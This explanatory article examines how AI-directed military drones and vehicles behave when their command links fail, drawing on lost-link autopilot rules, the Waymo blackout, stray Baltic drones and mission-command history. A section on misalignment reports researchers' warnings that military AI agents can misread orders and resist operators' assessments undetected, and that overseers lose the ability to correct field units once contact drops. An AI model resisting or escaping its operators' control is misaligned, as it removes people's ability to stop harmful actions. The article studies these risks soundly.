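# How much autonomy AI-directed machines need when their communications fail

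## The controller, its field units and the links between them

Armed forces now use uncrewed machines for much of the work that people used to do in person, such as watching an area, carrying supplies, clearing mines and striking targets. A human operator usually steers each machine from a distance. This takes many operators, so several armed forces are building AI systems that plan a whole mission, break it into tasks and assign them to drones, ground vehicles and boats. A *central controller* is such a system together with the people who command it. A *field unit* is a machine with its own onboard AI that carries out part of the mission away from the controller. The *link* is the channel that carries orders to the field unit and its reports back to the controller.

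An enemy, a hillside or a satellite fault can cut the link. The field unit then has only its last orders, its own sensors and whatever its makers and commanders have allowed it to do alone. Armed forces have long had to decide how much human subordinates may do alone, but the question is recent for machines that can interpret a goal.

### Two layers of military AI

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes two levels at which AI works in a modern force.

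The lower level is the single machine. Most drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats today depend on a continuous link to a person who steers them, identifies targets and fires. A machine with real autonomy would need only a goal. It would then plan its own route, navigate without satellite positioning and find what it had been sent to find. Bondar and Mande judge that nobody has yet fielded a machine that does all of this, though narrower functions such as automatic target recognition are already routine in Ukraine.

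The CSIS analysts use "orchestration" to mean the software layer above the machines. It merges sensor feeds into one shared picture, keeps aircraft out of each other's way, assigns tasks and tracks whose drone is where. Ukraine's version, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. It now serves a force that uses about 400 types of drone and hundreds of thousands of drones a month. People still make the decisions, and the analysts count three to six people behind a single strike by a first-person-view drone, whose pilot sees through its camera. They expect orchestration software eventually to make many of those decisions itself, and they want US rules on autonomous weapons to cover it.

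The controller becomes more valuable with each field unit it directs, but each unit also adds a communication link that can fail. If the units can do nothing on their own, the force loses most when its enemy is trying hardest to disrupt it.

### A one-sentence order

Scout AI, a Californian start-up founded in 2024, showed both layers working together in a demonstration at a closed site in central California, reported in February 2026. According to TechSpot, an operator entered a short command into a program named Fury Orchestrator, telling it to destroy a blue truck a certain distance from an airfield and confirm. An AI model with more than 100 billion parameters (numerical values learned in training, whose number is a rough measure of a model's size) turned the command into a plan. It then delegated parts of the plan to models of about 10 billion parameters, one on a ground vehicle and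 others on drones. These smaller models issued commands to the software that drives and flies the machines. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, and one of them found the unoccupied truck and destroyed it with an explosive charge.

The smaller models are vision-language-action models. As Flaherty explains in *Swarm control*, such a model receives video of the machine's surroundings and an instruction in words, then outputs commands that the machine can execute. Older systems followed branching scripts that engineers wrote by hand. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, Scout AI kept the low-level code that keeps each vehicle stable and added its models on top, so that a commander could ask for "the red vehicle" and the software would search for it.

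Accounts of the human role differ. TechSpot reported that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. Scout AI's own release (2026) described a commander who approves the plan before anything moves and an operator who stays "in the loop for supervision". These accounts can both be true, since a person may approve a plan and watch it unfold without intervening. But the operator can supervise this way only while the communications link works.

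The vulnerable link is the one between the large model and the vehicles. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports that the large model can run in a secure cloud or on an isolated computer on site, while the small models run on the vehicles themselves, where size, weight and power are limited. A vehicle that loses this link therefore has to rely on a model about a tenth the size of the one that made the plan. Losing the link between the commander and the large model would stop new orders, but not a mission already approved. Jamming can't separate the small models from the flight software because both run on the same machine.

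A drone that loses its link also stops receiving direction from the orchestrator, which in Scout AI's account keeps working after the mission starts. When one drone identifies the target truck, the orchestrator redirects the others. It enforces limits on the whole fleet, including timing, phases and "operational authorities", and it issues updated intent to keep the machines in line with the commander's objectives. A drone that was cut off would still have its task, in words, and a model able to interpret them, but it would not learn that another drone had already hit the truck or that the commander had called off the strike. Scout AI advertises the software as able to work in degraded communications, but neither its release nor TechSpot's report describes a run in which anyone cut the link.

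### The scale of present plans

The plans are much larger than an experiment with one truck and a handful of drones. In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, chose three companies to write prototype software for coordinating "hundreds or thousands of uncrewed assets" (*DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms*, Washington Technology, 2024). That effort, part of the Replicator programme, gave way to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025. The group started with $225 million. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, according to CSIS.

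On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across all the US services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a four-star officer would lead it and that the Pentagon would ask Congress for legislation. An internal memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working capability. The memo's signatories added that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no legislation, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

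Ground trials are more modest. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes US Army robots at Fort Knox, Kentucky, that can search for targets and coordinate attacks. In Kenya, the British Army connected two ground robots directly to its digital targeting network for the first time and used them as forward scouts, according to *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster* (Szondy, 2026).

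### How links fail

The best-known cause of a lost link is jamming, in which an enemy drowns out a radio signal with noise. Links can also fail without an enemy, because many radios work only along a clear line of sight, which a ridge blocks, as does the curvature of the Earth over long distances. Damage to an antenna or a relay also breaks the link.

Sometimes a force stops transmitting on purpose, because its radio signals can give away its position. Braszko (2025) warns in *Fiber Optic Drones*, a paper for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, that even the faint emissions from a cable-controlled drone's ground equipment could eventually expose its operator. A field unit under radio silence may still be able to receive orders, but the controller cannot tell whether they arrived.

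The owner of a network can also cut off service. Reuters' *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) cites the agency's earlier report that Elon Musk switched off Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory.

The same article, drawing on internal US Navy documents, records three kinds of communications trouble in tests of drone boats off California. In April 2025 Starlink had difficulty carrying the data needed to control several boats and aircraft at once. Over the summer the connection was intermittent, for reasons that were not immediately clear. In August a worldwide Starlink outage left two dozen boats adrift and stopped operations for almost an hour.

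Each of these was a disruption to the person in charge of the test, but they pose different problems for a field unit. A dead link is in some ways the easiest to handle. After a fixed period of silence, the machine can switch to its *lost-link rule*, a behaviour set in advance, such as holding position or returning to base. The rule may suit the circumstances poorly, but everyone knows what it is.

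An overloaded link that is too slow for remote steering may still be ample for sending goals, because a one-sentence order takes about a hundred bytes, while even modest video takes something like a million bits every second. This is a strong practical argument for machines that accept goals. However, a controller that cannot receive the video has to give or withhold approval based on the field unit's own summary of what it has seen.

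Delay causes a different kind of harm. A truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second. If a picture takes one second to reach the controller and the reply takes another, the truck moves about 28 metres before the reply can take effect. Remote steering degrades first, but longer delays also undermine decisions, because an instruction to strike may arrive after the reason for it has gone.

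Intermittent contact is probably the hardest condition to write rules for. When contact drops, neither the controller nor the machine can predict whether the loss will last ten seconds or the rest of the mission. A machine that applies its lost-link rule at once will abandon its task at every brief interruption, but one that waits too long may drift, or circle until its battery is flat. By the time contact returns, the controller may have given the job to another machine, and the first machine may have already done it.

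### What cables, relays and mesh networks can fix

Engineers can address several of these failures, most directly by doing without radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries video and commands. As Braszko explains, jamming then has almost no effect, the drone can work inside buildings and tunnels, and many drones can share an area without interfering with each other's signals. But the cable can break, particularly when the drone circles an object. The spool's weight also reduces how much cargo the drone can carry, and the used cable can lead an observer back to the launch point.

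Cables are also limited by their range and supply. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) gives a typical operating range of 15 to 25 kilometres. *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026), from the London defence institute RUSI, mentions recorded cables of up to 50 kilometres. One Ukrainian officer told Ukrainska Pravda that fibre-optic models made up no more than 15% of the drones along the front, and soldiers complained of faulty spools. Cables are of very little use to a controller with hundreds of machines spread across a sea.

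Relays extend a radio link by splitting it into shorter hops. Russian forces have roughly doubled the distance at which an operator can control a drone and receive its video, to between 150 and 175 kilometres, by passing signals from ground stations through intermediate drones, according to a study by the Kyiv think tank KI Insights summarised in dev.ua's *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*. Each hop can add delay, however, so relays are poorly suited to precise control against fast-moving targets.

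In a mesh network, which develops the same idea, every machine can pass on messages for the others, and when one drops out the network finds another route. Militarnyi's *What is a Mesh Network and Its Role in the Military* notes that walls, terrain and interference still weaken each connection, that machines use more energy when they forward traffic, and that contact ends if too few machines remain or every route is blocked. Forwarding also requires transmitting, which conflicts with radio silence.

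Satellites reach almost everywhere, but a whole fleet that depends on one provider can lose contact when that provider fails, as the Navy's boats did. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of such wide coverage justify accepting this vulnerability. That seems a reasonable judgement about which network to buy, but it doesn't settle what the boats should do during the hour without one. All these remedies can make breaks in contact rarer or shorter, but none can guarantee contact against an opponent who is trying to cut it off.

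### Autonomy, discretion and misalignment

*Autonomy* here means a machine's ability to pursue a goal without a person directing each step. It comes in degrees and varies by function, so a drone may navigate alone yet be unable to recognise a target. *Discretion* is the range of choices that commanders let a field unit make without asking. The drones in Scout AI's test could presumably have picked out some other vehicle, but nobody had authorised them to attack one. Commanders can also grant a machine more discretion than it can use well.

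*Misalignment* is a lasting difference between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it want. Ordinary errors do not count as misalignment. Jeans reported for Reuters that one drone boat stalled during a Navy test, and a second ran into it while officials worked on a software glitch. Nothing in the episode suggests that either boat's software was pursuing a goal its owners did not share. Similarly, a drone that misreads an image and takes a farmer's blue truck for the enemy's is pursuing the right goal with wrong information, and a sharper camera might have prevented the mistake.

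Better information does not correct misalignment. New Atlas retells a story from the Second World War in which Soviet trainers taught dogs carrying explosives to run under German tanks. The trainers used Soviet tanks for practice, and the first use in combat ended in disaster because the dogs had learned to seek the tanks they knew. Better eyesight would only have helped them find Soviet tanks. A useful test for telling misalignment from a mistake is to ask whether the machine would still have done the harmful thing had it seen the situation correctly. One incident will often not settle the answer, since a misaligned machine and a mistaken one can act the same way.

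Researchers quoted by Defense One (2026) say that AI agents can misread orders and resist an operator's assessment, and that present rules for military AI include no means of detecting this. Simpler machines largely avoid the problem because, as the researchers put it, "a waypoint-following drone cannot misinterpret an instruction". Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official who supports military use of AI, says it is hard to verify that models of the kind Scout AI uses behave reliably, according to TechSpot. Critics add that retraining such models for war may remove restraints that their original makers built in.

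While the link holds, a sound controller has some chance of noticing and stopping a field unit that has gone wrong. When the link fails, the controller loses that chance just as the unit begins to rely most on its own judgement. This raises two questions for anyone who builds or commands such a force. Which goals and decisions must the controller hand over in advance for its field units to stay useful out of contact? And what new risks does handing them over create, even when the controller is sound?

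## What machines do today when the link drops

When most drones flying today lose contact, the autopilot only follows a few settings that someone chose before take-off. These settings determine how much silence counts as a lost link, how long the drone then waits, what it does next, and whether it stops doing that when contact returns. The makers of two open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, publish their rules in full. Many military aircraft run other software, but the lost-link rules made public after accidents look much the same.

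### A lost-link rule, step by step

An autopilot cannot detect a cut link directly, so it infers one when the ground station's regular "heartbeat" messages stop arriving. By default, ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, which covers helicopters and multi-rotor drones, treats the link as lost after five seconds without a heartbeat. A link can also fail in one direction only. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, the equivalent for fixed-wing aircraft, includes an optional check for a station that can still send but no longer receives, because the aircraft would otherwise continue as if the link were intact.

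If a person is steering by hand, the timeout has to be short. According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the drone keeps following the last position of the control sticks until the timeout ends, so a drone that was turning when it lost the signal keeps turning.

By default, a PX4 drone then waits for a set number of seconds, hovering or circling, to give the operator time to reconnect or step in. Operators can lengthen the wait for long flights, where brief dropouts are common, or set it to zero. A plane running ArduPilot first circles, partly because turning may bring its antenna back into contact, and flies home only if the link stays down.

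The operator's main choice is what the drone does after the wait. PX4 ranks the options from least to most severe: do nothing, hold position, return to the launch point, land on the spot, and stop the motors or terminate the flight, which may release a parachute. When two faults call for different responses, PX4 uses the more severe one, so a drone set to return if it loses manual control and to land if it loses the ground station will land if it loses both. ArduPilot also lets a drone on a pre-planned mission ignore the loss and continue.

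If a machine resumed its task as soon as the link returned, an intermittent signal could make it switch repeatedly between flying home and flying out. ArduPilot's multi-rotor software avoids this by staying in its failsafe mode until someone selects another. Its planes resume their task if contact returns during the first stage of the failsafe, but not once the second has begun. One pilot can easily redirect one drone, but a controller that regains contact with three hundred machines at once has to decide again what each should do and send the orders over a link that may not last.

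These rules depend on time, position, battery charge and the state of the equipment, but not on the mission's purpose. A drone guiding an ambulance out of a minefield can have the same settings as one photographing a wheat field. Each available response goes badly wrong in some circumstances.

### Holding: the San Francisco blackout

Holding position works well when the link drops briefly. In a long outage, a hovering drone drains its battery, and some places are bad to stop in.

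Waymo's driverless taxis ran into the second problem on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. The remote staff could not keep up, and replies came late. Waymo did not blame the radio link, but a late reply leaves a car waiting at a junction much as a broken link would.

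In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for unrelated reasons such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The cars operated well for the first few hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service 55 minutes later.

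The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits the remaining 4% of stops. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops as cars. Even if fewer cars stalled, the harm was serious. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

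Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not appear to be a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about any single car, but a rule that works for one car is a poor rule for a fleet if it fails when hundreds of cars follow it at once. The same concern applies to a military controller, which would also be running a fleet.

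Waymo has since built a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. Its product director, Chinmay Jain, said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars with this information no longer need to send a query at traffic lights that have lost power. One message replaces thousands of separate queries, but the cars still have to receive it.

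### Returning, landing and shutting down

Returning to base when the link drops saves the drone but abandons its task, so an enemy who knows this rule can send drones home by jamming them. Drones can also fail to return.

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from Patuxent River in Maryland. Ground operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The software should have brought the helicopter back to base, but the helicopter flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction, into the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said the helicopter was about 40 miles from the capital.

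The Navy found a "software anomaly" and wrote a correction. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, reported that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, and the software dropped the routine. If that account is right, the rule was sensible and the link was briefly working, but the software could not handle a command arriving at that moment. A test that cuts the link cleanly would never expose such a fault, but an intermittent link gives it many chances to appear.

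The Fire Scout did broadcast a code to tell air traffic controllers it had lost communications. The Register also described an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan that failed to follow its safety routine. Its operators never regained control, and an American fighter shot it down before it could cross a border.

To return home, a machine must also know its position. An enemy who jams the control link may well jam satellite navigation too. If a PX4 drone in an autonomous mode cannot navigate home, it tries to land where it is, and without a usable estimate of its position it just descends.

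Landing brings a drone down quickly, but landing on enemy ground gives the drone to the enemy, and landing in the sea usually destroys it. Stopping the motors in flight is more dangerous for anyone below. PX4's developers leave automatic flight termination off by default, even for a drone that leaves its permitted area, because of the danger.

### Continuing: stray drones in the Baltic

A commander whose drones face constant jamming will often want them to continue their mission when the link drops, since otherwise jamming alone would defeat them. A drone can do this only if it can determine its position.

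Ukraine has sent thousands of drones at Russian targets near the Baltic, and some have come down in Estonia, Latvia and Finland instead. After wreckage and a crater were found in Estonia's Tartu County in August 2025, the country's security chief, Margo Palloson, said the drone might be a Ukrainian one that Russian jamming had diverted, according to TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* (2025). On 25 March 2026, another drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant. Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026) lists further cases from that spring, including two drones that came down in Finland on 29 March and one that struck an empty oil tank in Rezekne, Latvia, nearly 50 kilometres from the Russian border, on 7 May. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the failure to stop the Rezekne drone,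 and the prime minister resigned three days later.

On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a probably Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports heavy Russian electronic warfare at the time, including jamming and "spoofing", which means sending false satellite signals that give a receiver the wrong position.

By December, Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in Estonian airspace on 12 days (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Six of the drones fell on Estonian territory. The 39 were at most about 2% of the thousands launched at targets nearby.

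It is unclear how many of these incidents were caused by jamming. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones that reached Latvia. Analysts at KAS, a German political foundation, think that claims of systematic takeovers are probably exaggerated and that most cases more likely resulted from disruption that led to navigation errors. Herem said that human or technical mistakes in setting the routes were also possible. He had no confirmed explanation for a drone that flew over Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia on 11 November. NATO scrambled jets that night after at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

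It is also unclear whether these drones had a control link. They are still good evidence about the "continue" option, because a drone flying a stored route is in the same position as one programmed to continue after losing contact.

The standard safeguard is a geofence, a boundary stored in the software. PX4 supports two, so a drone can hold position at the inner one and take a more drastic step at the outer one. But the autopilot checks the boundary against its own estimate of the drone's position. If false signals have shifted that estimate by 50 kilometres, the drone can cross a real border while its software places it well inside the geofence. PX4 can also compare the positions from two satellite receivers and respond when they differ. If both receivers accept the same false signal, however, the positions will match, so PX4 will detect no fault and start no failsafe.

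### A more gradual handover

All these rules switch a machine from remote control to a fixed routine in one or two steps. In *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments*, Romaniak and Levus tested a more gradual design, intended for robots that carry ammunition or evacuate casualties. Their software monitors the link and switches the robot among three modes. On a good link, the operator steers. On a poor one, the robot helps by keeping itself stable and avoiding obstacles. When the link drops, the robot follows a planned path or makes a safe stop. The robot also stores time-stamped commands to bridge short gaps and sends only the important parts of the video.

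The two researchers, from Lviv Polytechnic National University, compared this design in simulation with an older one that sent full video at a constant rate and never changed mode. They simulated links with interruptions of 5 to 10 seconds and links that randomly lost up to 30% of data packets. The new design reduced the share of commands that were lost or expired from 45% to 8%. It recovered from an interruption in under a second, compared with three to five seconds for the older design. On a stable link the new design was slightly slower, taking 150 milliseconds per command instead of 120.

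The baseline system was weak. In a separate test on a degraded link, it tried to send 8 megabits of video a second through a channel that carried one, so almost any compression would have helped. Romaniak and Levus did not test the parts of their design separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from storing commands and how much from the robot's autonomy. They also acknowledge that their simulator does not reproduce the bursts of losses that occur on real radio links. The 8% figure measures whether orders got through, not whether the robot chose well between carrying on and stopping when it was out of contact.

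### Finishing an attack that a person began

In Ukraine, the most widely used autonomy covers only the last stretch of a flight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment and a former drone operator, described it in an interview reported in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The operator finds and marks a target. Software on the drone then tracks the target and corrects the flight until impact, even if the video and command links fail. The Hornet, one of the drones with this function, communicates through a Starlink terminal and can lose the signal without enemy interference when it dives steeply.

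This is a "continue" rule with a very narrow task. A person has already chosen the target, the target is in the camera's view, and the drone usually has only a short flight left. Nobody can call off the attack during that flight, but the situation also has little time to change.

Other functions let machines operate for longer without contact. When jamming blocks satellite positioning, some Ukrainian drones navigate by comparing camera images of the ground with stored satellite maps. This would address the most likely cause of the Baltic incidents, though open water such as the Gulf of Finland has few visible features to match. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in lorries and launched them close to Russian air bases. According to 24 Канал, drones that lost their signal continued along programmed routes and struck their assigned targets.

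The best-known hit rates come from an earlier CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). Bondar put the success rate at 10 to 20% for drones under manual control and around 70 to 80% for drones with autonomous navigation. A gap that wide is probably real, since jamming often breaks the manual link just before impact. But these are round wartime estimates, not results from a controlled trial, and the crews, targets and intensity of jamming may have differed between the two groups. If the higher figure counts only drones that got close enough to lock on, it also leaves out those that failed earlier.

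Manufacturers have an obvious interest in such numbers, and some official figures don't measure how often the machines succeed. For example, Ukraine's defence ministry has said that its technology automates up to 95% of the cycle of intercepting an enemy drone, which is the share of the work that software does.

### Machines that choose their own targets

Zhluktenko said Ukraine's drones are not yet fully autonomous, because an operator still picks the target. The evidence about Russian machines is less clear. In 2026, CSIS analysts Bondar and Mande judged that nobody had fielded full autonomy on the machine itself, though they thought Russia had come closest with a drone called the V2U. Yet they call the V2U "fully autonomous", and later in the same analysis they say Russia already has such systems in combat. These statements are consistent only if "fully autonomous" means less than handling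 the whole sequence from goal to strike, which was the standard they used in their first judgement.

In 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya reported that drones had pursued retreating troops and supply convoys during fighting there the year before. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, as an example of a lethal autonomous weapon, and wrote that such weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. It described what the weapon could do, but did not establish that any Kargu-2 selected a target by itself in that battle, or that one killed anybody. Many news reports nevertheless described the fighting as the first time a machine had hunted people on its own.

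On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that analysis of the wreckage showed an AI system on the drone had chosen the target itself. Wreckage is better evidence than marketing material, but it is more useful for identifying a drone's equipment than for establishing what its software did in the final minute. The article introduces an interview with the communications director of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for drones. He has a commercial reason to stress how far the technology has come, although that does not make the report false.

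Ukraine has something similar in the Bumblebee, a drone from Swift Beat, which belongs to former Google chief Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua, the drone's software can pick out a particular target from a stored set, lock on and guide the drone to it, with or without a pilot.

If these accounts are accurate, drones on both sides can now select a target without a live link, and the CSIS judgement holds only if read strictly. Choosing an object that matches a stored type is one step in the sequence. None of these reports describes a drone that assessed whether the attack still served its commander's purpose, or whether a petrol station was a proper target.

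General-purpose AI models might one day supply some of that judgement, and they can already control a robot to some extent. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is impressive for a general-purpose model, but a machine that nobody can reach or correct would need to fail far less often. GPT-6.2 Astra also runs in data centres, so a field unit that lost its link would also lose the model.

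## What armed forces learned from acting without contact

The lost-link rules in today's drones specify what a machine does when it loses contact, but not the purpose of its mission. Before radio, a general could not speak to an officer ten miles away, so many armies came to rely on the officer's understanding of the purpose. *Mission command* is the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them decide how. An officer who knows the purpose can keep working toward it after the plan has failed.

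### How mission command works

In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant, who commanded the Union armies in the American Civil War, wrote to William T. Sherman, telling him to break up the Confederate army under Joseph E. Johnston and do as much damage as he could to the enemy's war resources. Grant offered no plan of campaign and left Sherman "free to execute" the task in his own way, but he asked to see Sherman's plan early. Sherman sent it six days later and restated the purpose in his own terms, saying he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against a third Union general, Nathaniel Banks.

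*Mission Command* (2019), a current US Army doctrine manual, reprints this exchange as a model. Grant's part is what soldiers now call the *commander's intent*, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when plans or communications fail. The Army wants the statement to be no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels down can remember it without the written order.

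After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lieutenant Colonel Brad Webb had seven military helicopters on the US east coast and an order that amounted to "go help Americans". According to the US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), his crews flew on that order for seven days, supporting medical and rescue teams at the World Trade Center and the Pentagon. The order could be so short because the crews already knew what helicopters are good for in a disaster, whom to coordinate with and which risks were worth taking. A machine given the same order would have only the background knowledge its makers had supplied.

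A commander also sets limits, which are tighter when units must work together closely. In a helicopter assault, the US Army controls the flight and landing in detail because a mistake in timing could be disastrous, but it gives soldiers more freedom to decide how to fight on the ground.

Subordinates also need resources. During the 1991 Gulf War, headquarters gave an American wing in Turkey three broad tasks in northern Iraq: attack the air bases, tie down ground forces near the Turkish border, and strike nuclear, biological and chemical sites. It also gave the wing strike aircraft, tankers, jammers, reconnaissance, rescue and a planning staff. The wing could therefore plan its own 50 to 60 combat flights a day, and headquarters only occasionally assigned a particular target.

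The US Army uses the term *disciplined initiative* for how subordinates should act when their orders no longer suit the situation. They follow their orders until they realise this, and then act to achieve the commander's intent. They should consider whether the action would further that intent, and whether its benefits outweigh the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. If there is time, they contact the commander first. If they cannot reach the commander, or an opportunity is about to pass, the Army says they "must depart from their orders". It tells those in doubt to act if they can do so within the intent.

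Before a mission, subordinates give the commander a "backbrief", in which they explain what they plan to do to carry out the order. Bungay's *Strategy as Intent* traces the practice to the Prussian army. Sherman's letter served as a backbrief. A backbrief reveals misunderstandings while they can still be corrected, and it gives the commander a fair idea of what a subordinate is probably doing when contact is lost. After acting alone, the subordinate reports as soon as contact allows.

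### From Prussia to NATO

The US Army traces mission command, or *Auftragstaktik* in German, to the reforms that followed Napoleon's victory over Prussia at Jena. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, dates it later, to December 1858. That month, the Prussian regent ordered his generals to stop intervening too early in their subordinates' work, because it spoiled the subordinates' pleasure in the service and stunted their independence. The order was for peacetime training, but it proved timely because breech-loading rifles were about to make closely packed formations suicidal, and dispersed troops were harder to direct.

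Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff, supplied the theory. After beating Austria in 1866, he complained that senior officers had given too little direction, but also that junior officers acting on their own had got into trouble and lost men needlessly. His guidance of 1869 told senior officers to explain their purpose and include in their orders everything subordinates could not work out for themselves, but nothing else. *The Art of Action*, Stephen Bungay's book applying Moltke's ideas to business, presents tighter control as the obvious remedy, which Moltke did not choose.

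Bungay draws from this the general claim that the better people agree on what to achieve and why, the more freedom a commander can safely give them over how to achieve it. This seems right about disagreements over aims but is less convincing about coordination, since two units with identical aims can still collide when they are out of contact.

The method had serious opponents within the German army. The "normal-tacticians" wanted standard formations and binding procedures, fearing that officers acting on their own would scatter the army's firepower. The field manual of 1888 favored initiative, but the dispute continued until the regulations of 1906.

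The practice was also less consistent than its reputation suggests. The Australian article draws on Marco Sigg's study of German practice from the 1860s to 1945, which found less initiative than expected at the lower tactical levels and a good deal of abuse at the higher ones. Some senior officers in the Second World War pursued their own plans and justified them by their orders "to destroy the enemy", which were broad enough to excuse almost anything. In the three wartime divisions that Sigg studied closely, better communications were one reason junior officers decided so little for themselves.

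Martin van Creveld described the same tendency towards central control in *Command in War* (1985). The bookseller Powell's summarises his finding as "an endless search for certainty", in which each new technology, from the telegraph to the helicopter, brought commanders new limitations as well as new possibilities. In Vietnam, van Creveld wrote, a company commander in a firefight might have his battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, with the brigade commander above him and more senior officers higher still, all wanting information. Van Creveld thought an army could respond to uncertainty either by gathering more information or by organising itself to need less, and he preferred the second. Most present plans for AI-directed machines combine the two approaches, using a powerful central controller for the first and field units that can pursue a purpose alone for the second.

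Mission command is now NATO's official philosophy, as *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes, and the US, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand forces all endorse it. The US Marine Corps goes furthest in expecting to need it. Marine doctrine treats degraded communications as a normal condition of war, in which authority has to move down to junior leaders whenever central direction becomes impractical, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026).

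### Sicily and Jutland

On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. They were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the seaborne landing. In the US Army's account, small groups started fighting wherever they came down. They cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and ambushed convoys. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. Some defenders stayed in their positions because they expected a much larger force, and others surrendered.

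The paratroopers had lost their plan, their positions and most of their contact with each other, but they still did roughly what their commanders needed. That basic point holds up, even though the Army took part of its account from a popular history website and the landing also succeeded for many other reasons.

Their task, however, left unusual room for error, because almost any disruption behind the beaches helped and nobody had to weigh one goal carefully against another. They also attacked whatever nearby "happened to look like" it belonged to the enemy. People can do that reasonably well because they notice when a lorry is full of farm workers or a soldier is trying to surrender. A machine that had the same instruction but was worse at recognising such things would be very dangerous.

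At the Battle of Jutland, on 31 May 1916, a British admiral waited for a signal instead of acting without one. Vice-Admiral David Beatty was scouting ahead of the main British fleet with his battlecruisers, and four of the navy's best battleships followed about five miles off under Rear-Admiral Hugh Evan-Thomas. When Beatty learned of the enemy, he turned towards them and signalled the turn with flags, which Evan-Thomas's flagship could not read through the smoke. People on board could see Beatty's ships turning away, but Evan-Thomas held his course for several minutes, and the gap roughly doubled. By the time his battleships joined the fight against the German battlecruisers, the Germans had sunk HMS Indefatigable, killing more than 1,000 men.

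Later that afternoon Beatty ran into the main German fleet and reversed course. Evan-Thomas again held his course, this time straight towards the Germans, until he received a late flag signal to turn, which he did under heavy fire.

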